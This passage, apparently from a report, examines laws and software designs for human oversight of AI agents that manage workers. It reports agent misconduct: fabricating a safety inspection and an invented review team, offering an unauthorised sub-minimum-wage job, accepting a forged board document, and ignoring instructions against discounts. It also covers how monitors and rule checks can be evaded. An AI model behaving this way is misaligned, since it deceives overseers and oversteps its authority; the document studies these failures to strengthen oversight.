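Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the business that uses the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.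 The business must also tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

These duties apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that legislators presented as a simplification, postponed them.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not automatically high-risk, because the classification depends on what a system is for. A supplier might sell an agent for "running a small business" and never mention staff. A business owner who then lets it dismiss people changes its purpose and can take on the supplier's duties, probably without knowing it. Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that the Act's oversight rules suit agents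 poorly, because agents are meant to work largely without people.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer attended a course and has a stop button, but would need an experiment to establish whether that overseer catches bad decisions.

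### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, contains the most detailed oversight rules written specifically for workers. Platforms such as Uber must have enough people to oversee their automated systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. This protection is unusual, and it is valuable because overseers who fear for their jobs have a good reason to agree with the software their employer paid for.

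Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The worker can get an explanation of automated decisions, talk to a competent contact person and, for serious decisions, receive written reasons. The worker can then request a review. According to Equinet (2024), a network of equality bodies, if the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation.

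Of the 27 EU countries, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the directive's requirements. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026).

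The delay matters to workers because a directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country turns it into national law. The Commission can take late governments to court, and the court can fine them, but the fines don't go to drivers who have lost their accounts. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for delays with a different directive.

The directive would probably not protect the staff of a café like the one Mona runs in Stockholm, even if the café were in Italy. It covers services that a company provides at least partly at a distance by electronic means, and baristas serve customers in person. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workplaces in general.

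### California's law against dismissal by AI alone

California, where Andon Market is based, has gone further than most American states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, too late to cover the worker whose dismissal Luna recommended.

Under the law set out in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

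The word "or" weakens this test. A reviewer could compare an agent's recommendation with the agent's own attendance log, find that they agree and never learn that the worker had permission to come in late. An earlier version of the bill required an independent investigation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final text does not. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version also entitled workers to a copy of their data from the past 12 months, whereas they can now obtain only a description.

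The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* expects parties to contest the term in court. The same test applies to notice. An employer has to send a written notice about the system only if it primarily relied on the system, and the employer is the first to judge whether it did. A worker who receives no notice may never learn that an agent was involved. Workers who reach a legal proceeding are in a better position, because once someone shows that the employer used a system for discipline, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

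The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than 23 hours' pay at $22 an hour, though a successful claim can bring other remedies. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers themselves sue for damages.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. According to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the bill would have covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and job assignments, included independent contractors, and required notice before use. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also wanted to see first how well forthcoming state privacy regulations worked.

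Those regulations define human involvement more precisely than SB 947 does. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The regulations also cover the allocation of work and pay. Employers must comply from January 2027. The regulations apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, so a shop with three employees would not normally be covered.

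Other states offer workers less protection. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited AI that discriminates in employment decisions and required employers to tell workers when they use AI for those decisions, but it doesn't require human review. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that included an appeal to a human reviewer, then postponed it before it took effect. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) described SB 947 as the first law of its kind in the United States, which seems right for a general rule on dismissal.

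### The United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling (automated evaluation of a person). Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

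The new wording clarifies the test but also makes its consequences milder. British employers may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the worker, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, wrote its AI guidance on human review before the Act changed the law, and planned new guidance to reflect the change. Under the existing guidance, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors and have the authority to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

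Ordinary employment law can require more than any of this. A British employer that wants to defend a dismissal as fair generally has to investigate and hear the employee's side, once the employee has worked there long enough to qualify. California has no such general duty, because employers there can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. SB 947 therefore adds more protection than a similar law would in Britain.

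### A dismissal signed after two minutes

Suppose an agent manages staff for a chain of shops and recommends dismissing a worker for nine late arrivals. A supervisor with the power to refuse reads the agent's one-paragraph summary and approves the dismissal after two minutes. She doesn't open the clock-in records or speak to the worker. She also approved the previous 60 recommendations.

| Rule | What the outcome depends on | Likely result |
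|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Whether she really influenced the decision | Solely automated, so the employer needs an exception and usually owes the worker human review |
| UK rules | Whether her involvement was meaningful | Solely automated but generally lawful if the employer provides the safeguards |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Her competence, training, authority and support | A probable breach if her workload allowed only two minutes |
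| Platform Work Directive, if the employer were a platform | Whether a human being took the decision | Doubtful, and largely untested in court |
| SB 947, from July 2027 | Whether a human corroborated the output | A breach, because she checked nothing behind the summary |

No rule in the table sets a minimum time. If the supervisor had used her two minutes to open the clock-in records and confirm all nine dates, she might have satisfied California's test. The GDPR would be harder to satisfy, because the records don't include the worker's explanation. But a supervisor who had worked beside the worker for two years and discussed the lateness with her the day before might need only two minutes to make a properly informed decision.

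What the agent does also matters more than its job title. If the supervisor had decided on dismissal herself and asked the agent to draft the letter, the limits on automated decisions would probably not apply. In a dispute over a case like Luna's, where staff supplied both a missing fact and a leading question, anyone applying these tests would first have to establish who had in effect made the decision.

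### Evidence that a review was real

The easiest way for an employer to prove that a reviewer has authority is to show a written rule that lets her reject the agent's decisions. Cases in which a reviewer did so without being penalized are more convincing. A competent reviewer must understand the work as well as the software. A log of which records she opened, and for how long, is good evidence that she had time to review the case and access to the facts. A statement that she "carefully considered all relevant information" proves little, especially if the agent drafted it.

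A record of overturned recommendations is probably the most revealing evidence, but it needs careful reading. Suppose the agent's recommendations are wrong 10 per cent of the time and a good reviewer catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. She would overturn 8 per cent of all recommendations, so her chance of approving 60 in a row would be 0.92⁶⁰, or less than 1 per cent. A record of 60 straight approvals would then be strong evidence that a reviewer was not catching mistakes at that rate.

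If the agent were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the same reviewer would overturn 0.8 per cent of its recommendations and would have about a 62 per cent chance of approving 60 in a row. A court would therefore need an independent estimate of the agent's error rate before it could infer much from an unbroken run of approvals. Reviewers could also make their record look better by overturning trivial cases, such as a warning with a spelling mistake.

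### Decisions below the threshold

Most decisions an AI manager makes are far less serious than dismissal. Suppose an agent gives one of a worker's four-hour shifts to someone else every week. At $22 an hour, she loses $88 a week, or $4,576 a year. Each week's rota seems to affect her less seriously than a dismissal would, so it might fall outside Article 22 and its British successor, although the combined effect over a year might not.

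SB 947 wouldn't apply either, unless the lost shift was a punishment. The AI Act covers task allocation that depends on a worker's behaviour or traits, but a rota based only on expected customer numbers may fall outside it. The Platform Work Directive counts decisions on earnings and working time as significant, so platform workers can demand an explanation of them. But the directive requires a human to make the decision only in cases of restriction, suspension, termination or equivalent harm.

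Courts can still interpret the thresholds broadly. In companion cases to the deactivation ruling, the Amsterdam court treated the automated assignment of rides and calculation of fares as decisions that significantly affected drivers. It is unclear whether that reasoning extends to a shop assistant with a fixed hourly wage.

Pay offers can also go unchallenged, for a different reason. An applicant who accepts $22 an hour may not know that the agent offered a colleague $24, so she sees nothing to contest. Daily instructions are even less likely to meet the legal threshold. An order to stay in the shop through lunch isn't usually a "decision" under these rules, though working-time law may forbid it.

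The rules also concentrate on decisions that go against the worker. If a worker asks for a month of shifts without a day off and an agent grants the request, human review of discipline would never catch it. The day-of-rest rule might apply, but someone would first have to notice the rota.

### Protection or an extra signature

McNerney argues for human review because employers who use AI to save money may otherwise let it harm people. Critics worry that employers will comply by just adding a signature. Ben Green's objection to oversight policies is especially strong for the GDPR, where a person's involvement has a legal effect as well as reassuring the public. If the involvement counts as real, Article 22 no longer applies to the decision, and the worker loses the right to contest it under that article. An employer therefore gains legally from having a reviewer, even if the reviewer never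 changes anything.

New York City's experience with hiring software supports the critics. Since 2023, a local law has required employers to publish bias audits of tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and some could decide that they were exempt because their recruiters kept enough discretion, so the low figure doesn't prove that they broke the law. But an outsider can't tell which explanation applies to a given employer, which is a serious defect in a law meant to make hiring transparent.

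The Uber drivers' case is the best reply to the critics, because a court examined what the reviewers had done and did not assume their involvement was meaningful. The drivers needed more than two years and help from an organisation that specialises in such cases. A shop worker who loses a $22-an-hour job will rarely have that much time or support, and under SB 947 she will depend on a public official to take up her case.

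## Software designs that leave fewer errors for people to catch

Most of an AI manager's decisions about staff are too small for any law to require a human reviewer, but changes to the scaffold can prevent some mistakes before they reach a worker. The best before-and-after case is probably Project Vend, an experiment in which Claudius ran the shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius didn't manage anyone, so applying the results to AI managers is an inference. However, Luna, the agent at Andon Market, later made several of the same mistakes.

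### Project Vend, before and after

In the first phase, in early 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Anthropic reports that when staff started ordering tungsten cubes, at first as a joke, Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist.

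Anthropic thought that Claudius gave discounts too readily because it had been trained as a helpful assistant, and that many of its other mistakes came from lacking good tools and instructions. *Project Vend* (2025) describes what Anthropic and Andon Labs changed in the second phase.

| Problem in the first phase | Change in the second |
|---|---|
| Sold goods below cost | The stock list always showed what Claudius had paid |
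| Lost track of customers and orders | A customer database and a tool for setting reminders |
| Risked ordering goods that customers never paid for | Payment links, so customers could pay before Claudius ordered |
| Guessed prices and delivery times | A procedure that made Claudius research both before replying |
| Gave discounts to people who asked | Better instructions and a supervising "CEO" agent |

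Claudius also got newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Its customers, Anthropic's employees, had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

Anthropic counts the required procedure among the changes that helped most. Claudius now based its prices and promised wait times on research, so both went up.

The new tools did not help with problems that nobody had foreseen. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and began negotiating pay. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and had no authority to hire anyone. A colleague of the employee had to point this out. The job offer was the closest Claudius came to managing people. A check comparing wages in outgoing messages with the legal minimum would have caught the low pay, but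 its designers would have had to foresee that a vending agent might offer jobs.

### Why the CEO agent shared Claudius's weaknesses

The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, set Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius had to report in a Slack channel and get approval for financial decisions. After Seymour was introduced, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved.

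Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up an item's full price rather than part of it.

A shop can give away more money in total while giving far fewer discounts. As an invented example, suppose the shop gives 100 discounts of $5, ten refunds of $20 and ten credits of $20, for a total of $900. After the change, it gives 20 discounts, 30 refunds and 20 credits of the same sizes, for a total of $1,100. An owner who tracked only the discounts would think the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

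Anthropic says Seymour and Claudius had many of the same blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. A request that seemed reasonable to one usually seemed reasonable to the other. When an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large amount of onions, both agents were ready to agree until a staff member told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Some nights they encouraged each other for hours in messages about "eternal transcendence".

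Wall Street Journal reporters testing the setup in their newsroom forged a document saying that a board had suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed it on to Seymour, who discussed it with Claudius and accepted it. Everything in the machine then became free.

A supervising agent can miss many more errors if it shares weaknesses with the agent it checks. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of ordinary errors but only 10 per cent of those that come from a shared weakness. If 70 of 100 errors come from shared weaknesses, it catches 7 of those and 24 of the other 30. It therefore misses 69 errors, compared with 20 if it caught 80 per cent of them all.

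Using a model from another developer should help, though perhaps not much, because several different models all recommended the applicant with the jumbled CV in Andon Labs' hiring test. Dividing the work more clearly may help more. Anthropic had more success with a second colleague, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise while Claudius sold food and drink. Anthropic thinks the clear separation of roles was part of the reason.

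### AI monitors that read the log

Andon Labs had too much agent output to read by hand, even with only seven vending machines. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes oversight agents that ran alongside the vending agents and reported obvious misbehaviour in real time. To save money, the company showed each oversight agent only a short stretch of messages.

These monitors often couldn't tell whether an agent was telling the truth, because the relevant facts lay outside the stretch they saw. So the lab also occasionally gave much longer stretches to a reasoning model. It had the agents summarise their reasoning and, once a day, reflect on their goals and actions. The report gives no figure for how much misbehaviour any of these checks caught or missed.

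At Andon Market, the automatic monitor that News Anyway describes makes a narrower check, for whether Luna has broken its standing instructions. Comparing Luna's actions with a definite text should reduce both false alarms and vague ones. It is unclear whether this monitor replaced the earlier ones or was added to them. Luna's months of leniency are not a fair test of it, because the lab may have seen the late arrivals and let them continue. Petersson, the lab's co-founder, said the oversight was designed to let the system show what it could do rather than to steer it in real time, according to Ynet.

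A monitor also adds to the overseer's reading, because someone has to act on its alerts. The designs below aim to reduce that reading. Andon Labs has used some of them, mainly human approval and a compulsory reference check, on AI managers with human staff. The best evidence for timers, better records and reminders comes from the vending agents. The checks on staffing, rest days and message hours are proposals based on what went wrong at the two businesses.

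### Timers that start the agent

According to TechFeed, Andon Labs thinks current agents typically follow direct instructions but are bad at retaining knowledge over a long period and acting unprompted. A timer works around this by giving the agent a direct instruction when it is needed.

Suppose a worker is due to open the shop at ten. At a quarter past, a short script checks for a clock-in and finds none. It starts the agent and sends it one line saying that the shop should have opened at ten, nobody has clocked in, and the worker wrote earlier that she would arrive by half past. The agent can message her or ask a colleague to go in, and the script checks again at half past. The same method works for a bakery's order deadline if the script checks two hours beforehand whether the agent has placed the order.

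Claudius's reminder tool was weaker than a timer tied to the rota, because the agent had to think of setting each reminder. Anthropic did not measure the tool's effect separately. A rota timer will raise a false alarm whenever someone forgets to clock in, and too many timers can make the agent nag staff.

### Records the agent can read but not write

Luna formally recorded six of one worker's 17 late arrivals. In a better design, the clock-in device writes each arrival to a database, and the agent can read these records but not change them. If the agent excuses a late arrival, the excuse and its reason go in a separate column. The code then shows the overseer the total number of late arrivals and the number excused. An entry of "17 late, 17 excused" would give the overseer as much reason to check the manager as the worker. The overseer would see it even though the policy counted only unexcused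 late arrivals.

The agent should not be able to write the record, because what it writes can be entirely made up. When a co-founder of Andon Labs asked a vending agent for its latest monthly safety inspection, which did not exist, the agent supplied a date, a list of findings and a link. Another time, it named four members of an invented pricing team and claimed that at least two of them reviewed every price change. An overseer who relied on the agent's account would have thought that people were already checking its work. The agent ran on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, and stronger models may invent less.

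A database can also be wrong about a worker, and its figures look more official than a manager's memory. Workers need to be able to see their own entries and add corrections or explanations. The code also has to stop counting late arrivals after the policy's 30 days, or it will penalize workers for lateness that a forgetful manager would have overlooked.

### Fixed rule checks

A fixed rule check is ordinary code that tests an agent's action after the agent has chosen it and before it takes effect. The result is the same however sympathetic the request is.

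| Check | Test | If the action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum staffing | People on the rota, minus those on leave, must not fall below the minimum | The agent can't approve the leave |
| Rest days | The worker must have at least one day off in the workweek | The worker gets a notice about the right to rest, and a person decides |
| Message hours | It must be between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. where the worker is | The scaffold holds the message until morning |

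The first of these would have stopped Luna from approving the day off that closed the shop, the second would have flagged the month of shifts without a break, and the third would have held Mona's night-time messages to the baristas in Stockholm.

Such rules are easy to get wrong. The message check needs an exception for shifts that start soon, since a worker whose 9 a.m. shift is cancelled would rather hear at 10 p.m. the night before than at 8 a.m. The rest-day check has to count days the way the law does. California counts within a fixed workweek, so someone who takes off the first day of one week and the last day of the next can work 12 days in a row without missing a weekly day of rest. A check that blocks seven consecutive days of work would stop rotas that the law allows.

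An agent can also unintentionally get around a rule, because the code tests only what its author wrote down. For example, an agent that can change the opening hours can pass a minimum-staffing check by closing the shop for the day, since a closed shop needs no staff. A check that only counts people would also accept two trainees working alone.

The hiring case at Andon Market is the closest thing to a test on an AI manager. Reminding Luna how its last employee had behaved did not change the outcome, but requiring at least one successful reference check before hiring did. It is unclear whether the lab enforced the requirement in code or only told Luna about it.

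Only enforcement in code prevents an agent from taking a forbidden action. Masters and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which must always hold, from soft ones, which an agent can break but is penalized for breaking. But their mathematical model uses penalties for both kinds, with a large one for hard constraints, so the manager agent could still break a hard constraint if the expected benefit were great enough. A check in the scaffold would let the agent propose a rota that breaks a hard constraint but block it from publishing that rota.

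### Permissions graded by seriousness

An owner can also decide in advance which actions the agent can take on its own, based on how much harm each action could do and how easily someone could undo it.

| Kind of action | Example | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo | A swap that both workers have accepted | Lets the agent act and logs it |
| Minor now, hard to undo later | Next week's rota | Publishes a draft, and workers have a day to object |
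| Serious | A pay change or a formal warning | Waits for a person's approval |
| Almost never justified | Posting someone's salary to the whole staff | Gives the agent no means of doing it |

An AI agent in Australia removed a person from a gym's waiting list because the booking software allowed it, according to The Next Web. Software can give an agent this kind of power without anyone intending it.

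The best evidence for human approval comes from purchases and emails. The vending agent Claudius had no way to pay, so a person checked every order. In another case, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded a vending agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The scaffold showed the agent only people's names, so it could not distinguish the impostor from the employee. The lab lost nothing, because a human still had to complete the purchase. Human review also stopped an agent's email asking MIT about licensing algorithms on behalf of a vending machine business. A reviewer can spot such absurd requests in seconds, but approval would catch fewer errors among ordinary requests for leave.

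Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an agent may not need to stop before a step that only reads information. This makes sense for software files but is too lax for a workplace, where watching a worker through a camera also counts as reading. The scaffold also needs a limit on the combined effect of small actions, because taking one four-hour shift a week from someone is minor each time but adds up. For example, it could require approval before anyone's hours fall by more than a tenth in a month.

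### Compulsory hand-over for pay, discipline and dismissal

An agent that is rarely uncertain will rarely ask for help, so for some subjects the scaffold should bring in a person whether or not the agent asks. The simplest way is to attach the trigger to a tool, so that when the agent tries to issue a warning, the scaffold opens a case for a named person and waits for their response.

This trigger does nothing when the agent lets a lapse pass, as Luna did with most of one worker's late arrivals. A trigger on the attendance record would have opened a case after the third late arrival in 30 days, regardless of Luna's judgment. Dismissal also needs a trigger based on its effect, because an agent that can't dismiss workers may still cut their hours to zero. A trigger on a hiring tool would have missed Claudius's $10 job offer, which it made in a chat message. Code can search outgoing messages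 for sums of money and words such as "hire", but it will miss promises worded differently.

Designers also have to specify what the agent does if no one replies to a hand-over. Staff at Andon Labs handled refunds for vending customers by hand, and once, when some customers wanted refunds, the staff did not respond for a while. After about half an hour, the business's CEO agent was describing a "nuclear" payment crisis, and it created many pointless notes and tasks. An agent with an unanswered question needs a deadline, a second person to ask, and instructions for what to do while it waits.

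Andon Labs has people approve and carry out dismissals, a design it has used with a real AI manager. A single dismissal can't show how well the design works, especially since the lab had steered the recommendation.

### Reminding the agent of people who are not in the chat

A worker who asks for leave describes her own situation. Before the agent replies, the scaffold can add who would have to cover, how often that colleague has covered this month, and what a closed day costs the shop.

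Andon Labs found that reminding vending agents of their profit goal, and asking them to consider whether a plan was feasible, helped counter pressure from customers' requests. One agent had run a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. When asked about the finances, it calculated that it had promised about $493,000 of goods for $40 in revenue and asked the lab for guidance. The orders were eventually cancelled. The lab reports that agents gave discounts even when their standing instructions explicitly forbade it, which suggests that agents need the reminder when they are making the decision.

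In these cases a person had already noticed the problem. The model might largely ignore an automatic reminder that appears before every reply, and nobody seems to have published a comparison. The reminder's content also matters, because one that mentions only profit could lead a people-pleasing agent to favor the owner over a worker with a good reason to be away.

### One leave request from start to finish

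Here is an invented request in a shop that needs two people on Saturdays. Dana and one colleague are on the rota.

| Time | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 2:10 p.m. | Asks for Saturday off to help her father move house | Dana |
| 2:11 p.m. | Records the request and promises an answer by 6 p.m. on Friday | Scaffold |
| 2:11 p.m. | Finds that leave would leave one person in the shop, and blocks approval | Staffing check |
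| 2:15 p.m. | Proposes a swap to Lee and Sam, the only colleagues with a rest day to spare | Agent |
| 5 p.m. | Lee says no, and Sam hasn't answered | Colleagues |
| Friday, noon | Ends the swap offer and sends the case to Maria, the owner | Timer |
| 4 p.m. | Sends the case to Maria's deputy, because Maria hasn't replied | Timer |
| 6 p.m. | Keeps Saturday's rota as it is, and gives Dana Maria's phone number | Safe default |

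The agent still writes to people politely and looks for an arrangement that suits them, which it does well. It can't close the shop to be kind, and it doesn't have to remember on Friday what it promised on Thursday. If Maria opens the case, she sees Dana's original message, the rota and Lee's reply, and can refuse, shorten the day or let one person work alone.

Keeping the rota unchanged is a safe default here because everyone has already planned around it, but it would be dangerous for illness. If Dana writes that she has a fever, the default should be that she stays at home and the shop opens late or not at all. The owner has to set a default for each kind of leave. Dana should choose the kind herself on a form, because an agent might file "my father is in hospital" under ordinary leave and delay an urgent request.

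### What these designs cost

Dana waits almost 28 hours for a "no" that a human shop manager might have given in a minute. Luna would probably have said yes at once. Dana might prefer either answer to the wait, since a quick refusal would at least have let her father find someone else.

These designs also give people more cases to review. If an agent makes 200 decisions a day across several shops and the checks send a tenth of them to a person, those 20 cases take five hours at 15 minutes each. In a shop with three employees, the same system might produce one case a week. The owner of a large business will be tempted to loosen the checks until someone can review the cases in an hour, whether or not the decisions that skip review are safe.

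Rigid software can do serious harm when nobody has the power to override it. The Conversation describes how a man named Diallo lost his job because a previous manager hadn't renewed his contract on a new computer system. Several automated systems, none of them AI, then carried out his dismissal, and his managers could neither explain it nor stop it. The article argues that better AI would have helped, since software with some knowledge of personnel matters might have recognised the mistake. An AI manager could question a rule's result and pass it to a person, as long as it has no power to set the rule aside alone.

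Fixed rules also enforce an employer's harsh policies more reliably than a human manager does. For example, a policy might require a warning for three late arrivals in 30 days, and a worker might have 20 shifts in that time, with a one-in-ten chance of being late for each. If the manager overlooks half of the late arrivals, the worker has about an 8 per cent chance of a warning. If code counts every one, the chance rises to about 32 per cent, even though the policy's wording is the same.

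Some workers might accept that in exchange for equal treatment. Success reports that 42 per cent of workers told Businessolver, a benefits company, that they would accept an AI boss, which it interprets as a wish for consistency, fairness and clarity. Software does apply rules consistently, but people wrote most workplace rules expecting a manager to overlook some breaches. An owner who moves a rule from the handbook into software should therefore first decide how often it should apply. At Andon Market, a third late arrival could reasonably have led to a conversation about the bus timetable, with a formal warning only if that failed.

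## Ways to organise human review so that it can change the outcome

Software can hold back a warning or a dismissal until a person responds, but that person may still approve it without much thought. An owner can make this less likely by changing how people review these decisions. Researchers have tested some of these changes on people who check an AI's advice, though apparently never on the overseers of an AI manager, and other changes have only been proposed.

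### One overseer with the power to reverse a decision

An owner should name one person who can stop the agent, reverse its decisions and restore a worker's lost shift without asking anyone else. Passi and Singh advise organisations that use agents to specify who can halt a process, inspect its records and contest a result. They also say this work should count as part of the person's job, with its own time, training and staffing.

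The overseer's workload needs a limit. If each case takes 15 minutes and the overseer has two hours a day, the limit is eight cases. The scaffold has to hold the ninth case until the next day or send it to a deputy. If the agent can act on that case before anyone reviews it, the limit doesn't protect the worker. An owner whose overseer reaches the limit every day should pay for more reviewing time or let the agent do less.

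Mitchell and colleagues also propose compulsory breaks, no targets for the number of cases reviewed, and overseers who don't benefit from what they approve. The last is hard to arrange in a small shop, because an owner who approves a pay cut saves the money. An outside personnel adviser could review the few cases in which the owner would benefit.

Owners can also stop calling the agent an employee. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, that label made some managers check less carefully. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, it also did not increase the use of AI, so owners probably lose little by dropping it.

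### Judging before seeing the recommendation

When an agent proposes warning a worker, the overseer could first read the clock-in records, the attendance policy and the worker's explanation. She would write down what she would do and why, and only then see the agent's recommendation. If she changed her mind, she would record why. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording a judgement first because people tend to agree with a suggestion they have already seen. The written judgement also helps anyone who later audits the case.

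Reviewers who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's are more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

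Having reviewers write down their own answer first does little to stop an unsure reviewer from deferring to the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. People adopted the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9 per cent when they were most confident. Switching when unsure is sensible if the AI is usually right, but an overseer who has never met the worker may be unsure about most disciplinary cases, and so give up her own answer in most of them.

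The overseer's file has to come from the original records, because an overseer who starts with the agent's summary sees the agent's view of the case before the evidence. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on any part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it. An overseer could then click on "nine late arrivals" and see the nine clock-in times.

### Slowing the reviewer down

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these steps come from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

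*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment with 199 people that tested three such steps. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these steps reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it, so overseers who choose their own review screen may pick the one that makes approval easiest. The steps also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than others, so they may not help much with the overseers who most need them.

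Asking reviewers to reflect has had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions made people think more critically about the AI's suggestions, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Showing them the AI's confidence worked better. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments, but an overseer who sees the same question 20 times a day will probably start to paste in the same answer.

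Slowing people down only when they are likely to be careless may work better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that forced pauses reduced over-reliance when the assistant inserted them at moments of high trust. A review screen could similarly add a pause after a long run of quick approvals. A one-minute pause before each of 20 serious decisions adds 20 minutes a day, but pausing before all 200 decisions in a busy chain would add three hours and 20 minutes.

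### Neutral questions and a conversation with the worker

An overseer who wants the agent's opinion should give it the facts and leave out her own view. In a case about lateness, she could provide the attendance record, the policy and any earlier warnings, then ask which step applies. The options should include doing nothing.

She can also test whether wording affects the agent's recommendation, for example by running the case ten times with a hint that the worker should be dismissed and ten times with a hint that the worker should stay. If the agent recommends dismissal nine times after the first hint and twice after the second, its recommendation depends mostly on the hint. The test takes a few minutes, though no one seems to have published one on an AI manager.

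Before any disciplinary step, the overseer should also speak to the worker personally. She can send the worker the dates in advance, ask what happened on each one and add the answers to the file in the worker's own words. The agent shouldn't conduct or summarise this conversation, because the worker may need to dispute something the agent said.

Talking to a worker can also mislead the overseer. Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson (2013) had students predict other students' grades. The students predicted less accurately when they had interviewed the person than when they relied only on background information such as earlier grades. An overseer could likewise be too lenient with a charming worker or too harsh with a nervous one, so she should ask mainly about things she can check, such as whether the agent gave permission or whether a delivery blocked the door.

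### A second reviewer for dismissals

Dismissals are rare enough that an owner can have a second person review each one, and that person should decide without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines in an Australian children's hospital, where the rules required a second nurse to check many of them. The nurses nearly always did the second check, but the second nurse usually knew what the first had concluded. Checks made with that knowledge led to no fewer errors than a single check.

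Even an independent second reviewer can't see a fact that is missing from the file. Suppose an agent recommends 100 undeserved dismissals. In 50 of them, the file shows the mistake, and a reviewer notices the mistake 80 per cent of the time. In the other 50, only the worker knows the fact that would reveal it.

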